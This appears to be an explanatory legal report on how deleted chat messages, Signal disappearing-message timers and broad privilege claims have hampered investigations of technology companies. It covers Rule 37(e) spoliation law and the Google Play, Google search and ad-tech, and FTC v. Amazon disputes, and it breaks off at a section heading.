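# Disappearing messages, privilege claims and lost evidence as barriers to investigating technology and AI companies

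## How investigators obtain records, and what the law does when records are lost or withheld

Lawyers, regulators, legislators and journalists who investigate a company rely heavily on its internal records, such as emails, chat messages, test results, slide decks and meeting minutes. In the United States, the main legal route to those records is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records that the other side requests. Government agencies can demand records before any lawsuit begins, and lawyers often loosely call those demands "discovery" too.

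A company may be unable to give investigators a record because an employee deleted it or software deleted it on a timer. Or it may still have the record but refuse to hand it over, claiming that it is a confidential legal communication. Both situations now regularly lead to disputes in cases against large technology companies, and American courts apply separate bodies of law to them. Most of the relevant law is federal, but state courts have their own versions.

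### The path of a single message

Suppose a product manager at a software company writes to an engineer in the company's chat program, "The test failed again. Can we ship on Monday anyway?", and copies a company lawyer. Two years later, a customer sues over the product. The company itself makes most of the decisions that determine whether the customer's lawyers ever read the message.

The earliest of them comes before the message is sent and concerns the chat program's retention setting, which fixes how long messages stay on the system. Some companies keep messages for years, while others use ephemeral messaging, which deletes them automatically after a set time. Laster (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, explained in a case about executives who used the messaging application Signal that its users can switch on automatic deletion for all their chats or for particular ones. If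 the company in the example runs a 24-hour timer and nobody there has reason to expect a lawsuit, the message is gone the next day and the company has generally done nothing wrong.

That changes when the duty to preserve begins. This duty, which comes from judge-made law, requires keeping relevant records once a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably expected. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, gives the test as whether litigation was pending or reasonably foreseeable. An opponent has no remedy for anything that disappeared before the duty began. If the manager wrote the message after an injured customer's lawyer had sent a threatening letter, the duty very probably covers it.

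The company should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff and systems to stop deleting records that the case may need. A written hold does not stop automatic deletion unless someone also turns that setting off. When the auto-glass company Safelite sued Nathaniel Lockridge, his lawyer told him on October 7, 2021 to keep everything relevant, and he received a written hold that November. His phone kept deleting texts older than 30 days until he noticed on February 3, 2022. By then, all his texts from before January 4 were gone, according to the software vendor Exterro. The judge found that Lockridge, "an experienced businessman", had been negligent, and granted sanctions, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. A company with thousands of employees runs the same risk with each of them. *Antitrust Sanctions* (Herrold and Jacobs, 2024) reports that the judge who declined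 in 2024 to sanction Google over its deleted chats said that a company that leaves its staff to decide what to keep does so "at its own risk".

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division rewrote their standard preservation letters and demands to make clear that they cover ephemeral messaging and collaboration tools, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024). National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Update Guidance to Reinforce Preservation Obligations Regarding Messaging Applications* (2024) notes that, in the agencies' view, the old demands had always covered such messages, though companies may not have understood this.

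Even if the message survives, the company's search may miss it. The customer's lawyers serve written requests, and the two sides then negotiate over custodians (the employees whose files the company will search), date ranges and search terms. The search will miss the message if neither the manager nor the engineer is a custodian, or if the search terms are the product's name and the word "defect" and the message contains neither.

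The company's lawyers then review the documents found in the search and set aside any they consider privileged. In one set of antitrust cases, Amazon's second review of its own privilege claims took hundreds of lawyers many months and covered nearly 140,000 documents, according to King & Spalding's *Washington District Court Limits Litigants' Ability to Claw Back Privileged Documents* (2025). The company gives the remaining documents to its opponent, a step lawyers call production. An opponent who thinks the production is incomplete can ask the judge to compel more, but has to make that argument without having seen the missing documents.

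### When the record is gone

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. When the evidence is electronic, federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on December 1, 2015. A judge can order a remedy under the rule only if the facts meet four conditions.

1. **Duty.** Did the party have a duty to preserve the record at the time? If not, the inquiry ends.
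2. **Loss.** Is the record really lost? If a copy exists elsewhere, the inquiry ends.
3. **Reasonable steps.** Did the record vanish because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it? If the party did take them, the inquiry ends.
4. **Replacement.** Can further discovery restore the record or supply an equivalent? If so, the inquiry ends.

The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* discusses a party who tries to destroy electronic evidence but fails because somebody else kept a copy. Under the second test, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction for that party, since nothing is lost, although a judge may have other powers to punish the attempt. In the example, the engineer's copy of the chat would preserve the evidence, so the manager who deleted it would avoid sanctions under the rule. A timer that deletes the chat for both people would leave no such copy.

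The third test is objective, so good intentions do not excuse a party that did too little. The law does not expect perfection, however. The committee of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafted the rule advised courts to consider what a party could afford and how much experience of litigation it had. Both considerations support a stricter standard for a large technology company, which has a standing legal department and several lawsuits running at any time.

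A case that passes all four tests can follow either of two branches. One applies when the loss has caused prejudice, meaning that it has harmed the opponent's ability to make its case. The judge may then order "measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can be substantial. A judge can treat particular facts as established, bar the party that lost the records from offering certain evidence, or let the jury hear about the loss. In *Hernandez v. DiBiaso*, a sexual-harassment suit in Illinois, the plaintiff had sold a phone that held relevant data. eDiscovery Today's *Sale of Cellphone Leads to No Intent to Deprive for Plaintiff* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge found no intent to deprive. He recommended letting the defendant tell the jury about the sale and the likely relevance of the phone's data, but not instructing the jury to presume or infer anything from the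 loss.

Prejudice is hard to prove because the best evidence of it is the lost material itself. The drafters assigned the burden of proof to neither side and left judges to assess prejudice case by case.

The other branch applies only if the party acted with what the rule calls "intent to deprive", meaning that it wanted to stop its opponent from using the record in the case. The judge may then presume that the lost record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell the jury that it may or must presume so. Both are forms of adverse inference. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, which means that the offending defendant loses without a trial. The opponent need not prove prejudice separately under this branch. Even after finding intent, the judge can choose a milder measure.

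Before 2015, the regional federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through carelessness could justify an adverse inference. Several, including the Second and Ninth Circuits, held that it could. The drafters of the 2015 amendment wanted one national standard, and they also thought the lenient courts' reasoning was wrong. Someone who destroys a document to keep it from an opponent probably believes it is damaging, so a jury can sensibly infer that it was. But careless people lose helpful and harmful documents alike, so the loss is not evidence of what the documents contained. On that reasoning, even gross negligence supports no inference, and the amendment therefore allowed the heaviest sanctions only when a party intended to keep the evidence from its opponent.

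Some courts took a decade to absorb the 2015 change. In the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man who accused police officers of excessive force wanted an adverse-inference instruction about a missing taser video. An officer had testified that the first of two recordings "had somehow been overwritten". The appeals court acknowledged that some of its own decisions after 2015 had kept using the old standard, and ruled that negligent or even knowing conduct is not enough to justify the instruction. It set the standard of proof at more likely than not, the usual one in civil cases, although some trial judges had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence. It also confirmed that a judge can decide the question of intent without sending it to the jury. Hoffer still lost, because the trial judge had doubted that the first video ever existed and had found no evidence that anyone destroyed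 it on purpose.

Direct proof of intent is rare, so judges may infer it from circumstances. In the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), Judge Hurwitz named three that count: the timing of the destruction, active steps to delete, and selective preservation. All three were present in the case of Alyssa Jones, a former waitress who sued a bar owner and then deleted text messages with her co-workers. She had removed some messages while keeping others from the same period, and she and a witness had bought new phones shortly after the court ordered them to hand over the old ones. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her whole case.

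Those clues fit a person who picks out messages to delete much better than they fit a corporate timer, which deletes everything, runs without anyone acting, and may have been set years before any dispute. An opponent must then argue from the company's failure to act and show that it knew of its duty, knew the timer was running, and left it on to keep messages out of the case. Under *Hoffer*, proving that the company knew both things does not satisfy the intent branch without proof of that purpose.

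Judges also cannot easily avoid Rule 37(e) by relying on their "inherent authority", a general power to control the conduct of litigation. Trial judges used to punish lost evidence under that power. A second *Judicature* article, *Amended Rule 37(e)*, explains that the rule's drafters meant to end this practice for electronic records. The Ninth Circuit applied that limit in *Gregory v. Montana*. Winston & Strawn's *Significant Sanctions Ruling by the Ninth Circuit Rejects Inherent Authority* (2024) describes the ruling as a strong signal that Rule 37(e) is the only tool available.

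### When the record exists but the company withholds it

Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It exists to encourage candour, because clients who fear that an opponent will read their questions may not ask them. The privilege protects the communications but not the underlying facts. In the example, the customer's lawyers can question the engineer under oath about whether the test failed, whether or not they obtain the chat message.

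Work product is a separate protection for material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they anticipate litigation. It is meant to keep one side from free-riding on the other's preparation. It overlaps with attorney-client privilege, but each protects some material that the other does not. A question to a lawyer about a contract can be privileged even when no one expects a lawsuit. An engineer's analysis of a failure, written to help the lawyers defend an expected suit, may be work product even if it doesn't ask for advice. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it, but need does not defeat attorney-client privilege.

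The manager's message is a hard case because it mixes business and law. The leading decision in the western states, home to many of the largest technology companies, is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (issued in 2021, amended in 2022). A company and a law firm had refused to give a grand jury documents about the company owner's taxes, and a trial judge had held both in contempt. They asked the appeals court to apply the broader test for work product, which protects a document if it exists "because of" anticipated litigation. The court refused and adopted the "primary purpose" test, under which a communication with two purposes is privileged only if the main one was to get or give legal advice. The judges warned that a looser test would encourage companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

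Under that test, copying in a lawyer does not by itself protect the manager's message. The message is privileged if the manager was asking the lawyer whether the company could lawfully sell a product that had failed its test, but it is a business record if the manager mostly wanted the engineer's view on the schedule, and its ten words could support either reading.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., uses a variant more favorable to companies. In a 2014 case about an internal investigation at the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, it held that legal advice need only be *a* primary purpose, meaning one of the significant purposes, because ranking two overlapping purposes can be impossible. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this but left the question open, and said the variant would change the result only in truly close cases. Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose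 Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021) records in a later update that the Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter and heard argument in January 2023. The Court dismissed the case that month without a ruling, so the circuits still differ.

An opponent contesting a privilege claim over a document it cannot read usually starts with the privilege log, the list on which a party describes each record it withholds as privileged, and why. Federal rules require a party to assert and describe its claims without prescribing a log, but a log is how parties normally comply, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) points out. The Supreme Court (2025) adopted amendments, in force since December 1, 2025, that require the parties to address the timing and method of these claims when they first plan discovery, so that disputes surface earlier. The company still writes the descriptions,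 however, and "Email requesting legal advice regarding product launch" would be a plausible entry for the manager's message on either reading of it.

If the log leaves doubt, the opponent can ask the judge to read the document privately, which is called *in camera* review. This is the most direct check on a false claim, but it takes up the judge's time, so it is practical for dozens of documents or a sample, but hardly for a hundred thousand.

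Under the crime-fraud exception, a communication loses its privilege if the client used the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. A client's request for advice about something already done stays protected, but a request for help concealing it from investigators may not be. Here too, the party seeking the communication must prove its case without having seen the document. The Supreme Court made this easier in *United States v. Zolin* (1989), which lets a judge read the document privately once that party offers facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the reading may reveal evidence of the crime or fraud.

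A company can also waive privilege, most simply by handing over a privileged document. Mistakes are certain in productions this large, so the law provides for clawback, the return of a privileged document that a party produced by accident. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the privilege survives if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the party acted promptly to correct the mistake. Under Rule 502(d), a court can order in advance that disclosure in the case will not waive privilege.

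This protection can be uncertain. In April 2025 Judge John Chun, in Seattle, refused to let Amazon take back three documents it had produced after a long second review, even though the parties had signed an agreement that invoked Rule 502(d). He held that another order in the case overrode the agreement, and that a production following so thorough a review was intentional. King & Spalding, a law firm, called the reasoning alarming and said it amounted to demanding perfection. The Ninth Circuit declined to intervene, and its *In re Amazon.com, Inc* order found that Amazon had shown no "clear and indisputable right" to mandamus, an extraordinary remedy by which a higher court overrides a trial judge while the case is still running. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which had backed Amazon, dates the Ninth Circuit's decision to June 25, 2025. Judge Chun's ruling was evidently not a general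 bar, because later that year he allowed two of three Amazon clawback requests in the FTC's case against the company. One of them was for documents released after a re-review, according to eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests* (2025).

### Who can compel what

Agencies, congressional committees and journalists also seek company records, but their powers differ from those of litigants. An agency such as the FTC can issue subpoenas and civil investigative demands before it has sued anyone, though it generally has to ask a court to enforce them if the company refuses, and the company can still claim privilege. A congressional committee can subpoena records for a legislative purpose without alleging any violation. Congress has long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind it, although committees often respect the privilege in practice. If a company keeps refusing,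 enforcement means a contempt vote followed by a prosecution or a lawsuit. Journalists cannot compel a private company to produce records. They depend on sources, on public-records laws that cover documents in government hands, and on court files, which a news organisation can ask a judge to unseal. Much of what the press learns about a company's internal messages therefore depends on what a litigant or agency has already obtained.

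All of these institutions have also had to limit how much they read, and AI relaxes that limit. An AI-equipped overseer is a court, regulator, legislature or news organisation that uses AI to search and analyse records. Its legal powers are unchanged, but it could read every document in a production instead of only those that match search terms, and compare every entry on a privilege log with the surrounding correspondence. It might well find the manager's message among ten million others. If a timer deleted that message two years earlier, the overseer has only whatever traces it left in other records. The rest of the dispute depends on how far better reading can make up for missing records.

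## The case that companies deleted messages to keep them from investigators

Enforcers accuse some of the largest technology companies of choosing tools and settings that destroyed employees' messages because the companies expected investigators to ask for those messages. Under Rule 37(e), whether a judge can impose the heaviest sanctions depends on that purpose. The evidence is stronger against Google than against Amazon. After hearing witnesses, a federal judge found that Google meant to keep its chats from its opponents. The comparable accusation against Amazon rests mostly on filings by the FTC. Amazon contests it, and the judge's ruling on it is under seal.

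### Google's chat default, 2008 to 2023

On September 16, 2008, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, emailed employees about their use of email and instant messages. He warned that the company faced "several significant legal and regulatory matters" and that opponents could obtain anything employees wrote through discovery and might use it against Google. He asked them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". He also announced that chats in Google Talk, the company's messaging program at the time, would be "off the record" by default. Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (2025), a collection of extracts from court filings, quotes his stated reason: "To help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages".

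A group of states led by Texas, which is suing Google over its advertising business, treats the email as close to a confession. The State of Texas' *Plaintiff States’ Motion for Spoliation Sanctions* (2025) asserts that Walker told employees in writing that the policy was designed to keep most chats from future adversaries. The quoted words do not go quite that far, because the states' sentence joins a phrase about "inadvertent retention" to one about legal discovery from a different passage. Still, both phrases are in the same email, and it is hard to see why Walker would mention pending legal matters while announcing a chat setting unless he thought they were connected.

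With history off, Google's system deleted each message after 24 hours, and nobody could recover it. With history on, Google kept messages for between 30 days and 18 months, or longer if a participant was under a litigation hold. History was off by default in every one-to-one chat and in many group chats, though not in named rooms with threaded discussions. An employee who wanted to keep a conversation had to turn history on in that conversation, and the change covered only later messages, so the remark that prompted it would usually still be deleted. The states add that any other participant could turn history off again, and that the chats Google has produced contain no record of when anyone did.

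Google applied Walker's advice to everyday work in an interactive employee course called "You Said What?!", which the states date to 2018 at the latest. In one scenario, a component has just crashed for the 14th time, and a fictional engineer has drafted an email to the team lead headed "This Thing Will Never Work". Employees choose what to advise the engineer, and one option is to chat "off the record" instead. The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) reproduces the feedback on that choice. It was "better than sending the email, but not without risk", because Google did not retain such chats as it retained emails, but a participant could still copy the conversation into a document.

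The exercise's stated advantage of chat over email was that Google would not keep it, and Echo's draft is the sort of message that a lawyer for an injured gStroller customer would want to find. Both points make it harder to read the exercise charitably, as a lesson in office manners about sending emails at midnight.

None of this broke the duty to preserve as long as Google had no reason to expect a lawsuit on the subject. That had changed by August 2020 at the latest, when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its Play Store for Android apps. Google sent employees litigation holds and automatically preserved their email, which they could not override, but it left the 24-hour timer running on their chats. Its instructions asked each employee to turn history on when a conversation reached a topic named in a hold notice, so employees had to decide in the middle of a chat what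 might matter in an antitrust case.

Google's opponents and the court learned of this slowly. In October 2020 Google told the court that it had "taken appropriate steps to preserve all evidence" relevant to the case, without mentioning chats. The plaintiffs asked about chats for many months before Google told them, on October 21, 2021, that it had not suspended the timer. When they moved for sanctions a year later, Google at first answered that it could not change the default for individual employees, but evidence at a hearing in January 2023 showed that it could. The Justice Department has since pointed to a 2015 Google launch document that described a control letting administrators at customer companies force chat history on for their staff.

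On February 7, 2023, two and a half years into the case, Google told the court that it would turn chat history on for all 383 employees under a litigation hold and stop them from turning it off.

### What Judge Donato found

In March 2023, after a two-day evidentiary hearing, Judge James Donato found that Google employees under a litigation hold "were unable or unwilling to follow" the instructions about chats, and sometimes disregarded them altogether. His ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023), is the firmest part of the enforcers' case because he made it after both sides had questioned witnesses and argued over the documents.

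Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president who had run strategy for Google's platforms, kept chat history off for his entire time at the company, including when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him under oath. He said he had done nothing to preserve chats for the case. When asked, he did not know whether the case concerned Google's contracts requiring phone makers to install the Play Store and other Google apps, which the plaintiffs had called a "principal subject" of their claims. Donato observed that a lawyer on the case would have recognised the contracts' relevance and that Rosenberg had not. In Donato's view, this was the basic flaw in letting employees decide which chats to preserve.

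Tian Lim, who worked on the Play Store, thought he was complying. He sometimes pasted chat messages into his own document, and more often summarized them in other documents where colleagues would see them. But he never turned chat history on, so Google deleted the original messages. He testified that it did not occur to him that he might need to save a particular remark, because "I'm under so many legal holds, it's impossible to think that way."

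Donato based his finding of intent on Google's decisions as well as on what its employees understood. The testimony of Rosenberg and Lim, taken alone, suggests confusion more than concealment. But Google could have preserved every chat once the lawsuits began, and it chose not to, without assessing what that would cost. It protected email automatically but not chat. It also decided not to check whether employees were saving anything, which Donato called a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. It gave the court a false assurance and did not disclose the timer until others forced it to. Some employees also knew the setting could be useful in a lawsuit. One wrote in a chat that they were "on legal hold" but preferred to keep history off.

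Donato concluded from all this that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process" and that it had lost the chats with the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for the most severe sanctions. He found that further discovery could not replace the chats. He also rejected Google's argument that the harm was small because the parties had agreed to search only 21 employees' files for the period after the lawsuit. He noted that the plaintiffs had agreed to that limit without knowing about the timer.

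Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's arguments that it took reasonable steps, that the rule does not require perfection, and that the plaintiffs had not explained what unique evidence the chats would hold. Google had already produced a very large body of contracts, emails, presentations and strategy papers. Donato accepted that nobody could now prove what the chats contained, but he thought it was clear that employees had used them for substantive business.

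Enforcers sometimes overlook the limits of Donato's findings. He wrote that Google was "perfectly free" to run a messaging service with any retention period it liked, and that he was concerned only with what it did after the lawsuits arrived. He assessed its conduct from August 2020, although the plaintiffs made some effort at the hearing to set an earlier date. The ruling therefore does not condemn the 2008 default itself, and it covers two and a half years of a practice that lasted more than fourteen. Donato also called Google's long silence "a mystery", since the company never explained it.

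The judge told the jury that it could hold the missing chats against Google, and the jury found for Epic. In a July 2024 order, he again described Google's failure to preserve the chats as willful (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025.

### What the search and advertising cases added

Two federal antitrust cases and the Texas-led suit have extended the account to other Google businesses and earlier years. Most of the additions are allegations from the plaintiffs' filings, though many quote Google's own documents.

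The Justice Department's main addition is its claim that Google gave investigators false information before any lawsuit. In October 2019, while examining Google's search business, the department sent the company a questionnaire about its electronic records and asked it to describe what employees actually did. Google replied on November 20, 2019 that it had put a legal hold in place and that the hold "suspends auto-deletion". The department says this was false for every chat with history off, and that Google did not acknowledge to it that these chats were deleted after 24 hours until January 11, 2023. A retention policy attached to Google's 2019 reply did say that a hold would preserve chats "with 'History' checked on", which might have led an attentive lawyer to ask about the other chats. But Google's own summary did not mention this limit, and the department says that through 2021 and 2022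 Google repeated its general assurances about collecting chats.

The department also quotes two internal product documents as proof that Google knew why its own employees turned history off. A launch document from July 2019 reads "users often turn History off to discuss sensitive topics", and a document from that September reads "people don't want chat to be discoverable". These lines are weaker evidence than the department claims. Both documents are about developing a chat product that Google also sold, and the lines refer to users and people in general, so they may describe customers as much as staff.

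Messages between named executives are better evidence. In July 2021 one likely trial witness in the search case told another that they should "chat live" to go over some history, because it was "best to not put in email". In April 2019 Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that he and two senior colleagues had used a history-off chat to discuss how the Chrome browser affected the number of searches Google received. Raghavan later ran Google Search, and Chrome's effect on search traffic was close to the centre of the government's case.

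The plaintiffs use Google's privilege claims to argue that its duty to preserve evidence began earlier than it admits. In its privilege logs, Google claimed work-product protection, which depends on anticipating litigation, from May 2019 for papers about the Justice Department's investigation. The department argues that if Google anticipated litigation enough to claim this protection, it already had a duty to preserve evidence. Texas and its allies apply the same reasoning to the advertising business and put the start at 2013, or arguably 2006, whereas Google concedes a duty only from September 2019. The argument seems sound, but each log entry shows only that Google anticipated a particular dispute, and the 2013 entries concern an FTC investigation rather than the suit that Texas filed in 2020.

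The states' most damaging claim about Google's litigation holds is that 61 of the 202 custodians in their case were not under one until 2022 or later, more than two years after Texas's first formal demand. A hold kept chats beyond their ordinary term, so an employee who turned history on but had not received a hold could still lose the conversation within 18 months. The states say millions of messages were lost in total.

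In the federal advertising case, which the Justice Department and several states filed in Virginia in January 2023, the plaintiffs gave the court nine pages of employee messages about the chat history setting, many of which Ben Edelman reproduces. Danielle Romain objected to turning history on for a discussion that touched on legal and competitive matters because "when history is on, it's discoverable". In another exchange, an employee wrote "we are advised to turn history off so messages are cleared after 24 hours", which sounds like official guidance. In January 2020 Chetna Bindra, who was under a hold, proposed a history-off thread that excluded a colleague. The plaintiffs say she wanted to exclude him because he was under a hold too.

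These messages show that some employees thought about discovery when they chose the setting. They can't show how common that was, because the plaintiffs chose them from a large production and such exchanges tend to survive only where history was on and somebody noticed. A few also have an ordinary explanation, though Bindra's proposal is much harder to excuse. One employee, for example, wanted to keep a discussion confidential and offered to note down anything important, as people did with sensitive conversations long before chat programs existed.

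Google opposed the plaintiffs' motion, arguing that they had filed too late, lacked clear and convincing evidence of intent, and had not shown that anything relevant was lost. At a hearing in August 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema called Walker's email an "incredible smoking gun" and said that Google's history would affect how far she could believe its witnesses on intent. When she ruled against Google in April 2025, however, she relied on the evidence she had and drew no formal inference from the missing chats. Judge Amit Mehta had likewise imposed no sanction in the search case in August 2024, though he expressed surprise at how far Google went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and litigants. All three judges severely criticised Google's conduct, but only Donato formally found that it had destroyed chats to deprive an opponent of them.

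### Amazon's executives and Signal

The FTC makes a similar allegation about Amazon, involving a much smaller group of people. In April 2019 some of Amazon's most senior executives began to discuss work on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They included Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, Andy Jassy, who succeeded him, and David Zapolsky, the general counsel. According to the FTC's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Production of Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024), Bezos and his team started the practice, and executives set Signal's timers to delete their messages.

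On June 17, 2019, the FTC wrote to Amazon that it was investigating possible anticompetitive conduct in online retail. The letter told the company to stop destroying documents that might be relevant and expressly covered electronic correspondence. Amazon sent its first litigation holds on July 2, but Bezos did not receive his until April 13, 2020, almost ten months after the letter. Amazon did not interview employees about where they kept their records until the summer of 2020, and it gave senior leaders no guidance on secure messaging until that October. In August 2021, it issued instructions for turning off Signal's disappearing-message timers. Executives were still using the timers in May 2022, when Amazon's log of their Signal use ends.

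Amazon says that its lawyers learned about the Signal messages only in the summer of 2020. The FTC doubts this because Amazon's general counsel had been using the app since 2019. Another executive testified that he did not think his hold notice covered Signal.

Nobody can recover the deleted messages, but Signal leaves a marker in a conversation whenever someone turns the disappearing-message timer on or off or changes its length. Amazon eventually photographed these conversations screen by screen. The FTC's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024) counts more than 300 instances in the images of someone turning on or changing a timer after Amazon knew about the investigation.

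The FTC has a few examples of what the executives discussed. In September 2019 Peter Krawiec, who ran corporate development, began a Signal conversation with a colleague, Carlo Bertucci, and they immediately turned on disappearing messages. Amazon's lawyers had emailed Krawiec about the congressional and FTC investigations two days earlier. In August 2020 Bertucci sent Krawiec a news article about antitrust enforcement against technology companies, and Krawiec turned on the disappearing-message timer. Bertucci later deleted Signal and everything stored in it from his phone, after receiving a legal hold. Other surviving messages to or from Bezos concern a Postal Service contract and press coverage of Amazon's refusal to sell advertising to makers of competing devices.

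The Postal Service and advertising messages show that executives discussed real business on Signal, but not that they wanted to hide it. The exchanges between Krawiec and Bertucci come closer to showing that, though the FTC is inferring a motive from timing. Amazon says the lawyers' email had nothing to do with the FTC's investigation and has withheld it as privileged, so the FTC cannot check that claim.

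Amazon (2024) gives a different account of why the executives moved to Signal. It says that agents of a foreign government hacked Bezos's phone in 2018, and that he adopted Signal for its security after the link to that government emerged in early 2019. About 40 million people used the application by 2022, including many government officials, and the U.S. Senate and the European Commission both endorsed it for work. Amazon argues that serious business there happens in its well-known six-page memos and in emails that it kept. Bezos testified that discussing anything of substance by text message would be "akin to business malpractice". Amazon says the executives used Signal to get someone's attention or to have quick exchanges on delicate subjects such as public relations and personnel.

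Amazon also points to its cooperation. It sent holds to about 400 employees, made forensic copies of 143 computers and 19 personal phones, and produced more than 1.7 million documents. It disclosed the executives' use of Signal to the FTC on February 14, 2022, in a separate investigation of its purchase of the film studio MGM, and on March 4 to the team investigating its retail business. It then invited FTC staff to read more than 2,900 screenshots, covering all the conversations it had collected in which someone had used a timer, relevant or not. Eight executives, including Bezos and Jassy, testified about their use of Signal. Amazon conceded that some relevant messages might no longer exist, but in the MGM investigation it described any such loss as a tiny fraction of what it had produced. It says that Bezos, whose hold came late, was already under holds in other matters and that it was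 preserving his communications on its central systems.

The hacking gives an innocent reason for choosing Signal and, to some extent, for using the timer, since an intruder who controls a phone can read whatever is stored on it, however well the application encrypts messages in transit. It doesn't explain why timers stayed on in work conversations after the executives had received litigation holds. The disclosure to the retail team also came almost three years after the executives began using Signal and six days before the Wall Street Journal reported it. The inspection was a generous offer, but FTC staff could read only the messages that the timers hadn't deleted. If the executives turned timers on when a subject became sensitive, as the FTC believes, the surviving messages would look harmless whatever the deleted ones contained.

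The judge has not publicly settled this. In 2024 the FTC asked for Amazon's hold notices and its instructions about Signal, which Amazon was withholding as privileged. The court refused for the time being, according to MLex's *Amazon scores win in spoliation dispute as US judge denies FTC move*. At the end of January 2026 the FTC and the states suing with it moved for sanctions. They asked the judge to assume that the Signal chats hid the anticompetitive nature of Amazon's pricing rules, Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Says Bezos, Amazon Execs Hid Evidence Via Signal App*. They also made a new accusation, quoted in MLex's *US FTC, states move for spoliation sanctions in Amazon antitrust case* (2026), that Amazon had for years deliberately deleted the unedited "raw" notes of business meetings, even after its duty to preserve evidence began.

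Amazon called the allegations "reckless" and asked for a special master, an outside lawyer whom a judge appoints to handle such disputes. According to Law360's running case summary, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, Amazon told the court in March that using Signal had never been a regular business practice and that it had hidden nothing. It also argued that the deletions had not harmed the FTC's case. The FTC replied that Amazon was proposing an "impossible-to-meet standard" for sanctions.

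Judge John Chun ruled on April 29, 2026. MLex's *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon* (2026) reports that he granted the motion in part, denied it in part and refused to appoint a special master. He filed the order under seal, so the public does not know what sanction he imposed or whether he found an intent to deprive. He presumably found that Amazon had failed to keep evidence it should have kept, since Rule 37(e) permits no sanction otherwise, but the lost evidence might be the meeting notes rather than the Signal messages. The trial is due to begin in late March 2027, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it.

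### A company default and a personal application

Google owned and controlled the system that deleted its chats. One administrative change could have saved them, and it took days when Google made it in February 2023. Opponents can therefore hold the company itself responsible and look for its reasons in the memo, the training and the written policies. It is harder to show what any particular employee intended, because the system automatically deleted all the messages of an employee who did nothing. Records of employees' choices are also limited. According to the states, Google kept a central log of when employees changed the setting, but only for 55 days at a time.

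Signal works in almost the opposite way. It keeps messages only on the phones of the people in the conversation, and Amazon's technical staff could not switch off a timer or copy messages to a server. Amazon had to approach each executive separately, and gives this as one reason why collection was slow. But someone has to turn on disappearing messages, the other participants can see that the feature is on, and the marker showing this remains after the messages have gone. An investigator can therefore point to deliberate acts by named people on known dates, which is the kind of evidence that the Ninth Circuit looked for in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*. The investigator usually lacks proof that the company wanted the messages deleted. This is less of a problem at Amazon than it would be elsewhere, because the users included the chief executive and the general counsel.

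In March 2022 Zapolsky told several executives to install Wickr, an encrypted messaging app that Amazon had bought. The company's version could save messages centrally for anyone under a legal hold. This supports Amazon's claim that it cared about security, but it also suggests that Amazon had a way to preserve encrypted messages while executives were still using disappearing-message timers on Signal.

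Wickr had also come up in an earlier lawsuit. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. Shortly before trial, Waymo learned that Uber employees had used Wickr and similar tools to exchange self-deleting messages. Judge William Alsup postponed the trial and ruled in January 2018 that Waymo could use the practice to explain gaps in its proof. He also allowed Uber to respond with evidence of disappearing messages on Waymo's side. The companies settled a few days into the trial, before the jury could weigh either argument.

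In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, another trade-secrets case between self-driving car companies, WeRide sued a former employee, Kun Huang, and a rival company called AllRide. AllRide left its email system deleting messages after 90 days, even after a judge had ordered it to preserve evidence, and its staff then moved to DingTalk, an application with disappearing messages. In April 2020 Judge Edward Davila imposed terminating sanctions, which meant that AllRide lost without a trial. A company that adopts disappearing messages after a court order can offer few plausible innocent explanations. Such explanations are more plausible for Google and Amazon, because Google's default was almost twelve years old when Epic sued, and Amazon's executives had started using Signal about two months before the FTC's letter arrived.

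## The case that companies labelled business records as legal advice

Unlike the deleted chats and Signal messages in the previous group of disputes, the records in these disputes survived, but the companies withheld them as legal advice. Enforcers and private litigants say that many were ordinary business discussions with a lawyer's name attached. They can prove this more firmly than they can prove what a deleted message contained, because a judge can read the withheld documents. Amazon and Apple withheld tens of thousands of documents that turned out not to be privileged. Several judges harshly criticised Google's use of privilege but did little about it. Meta's lawyers gave real legal advice, and the dispute is over whether that advice served to obstruct a lawsuit.

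### From an email to a log entry

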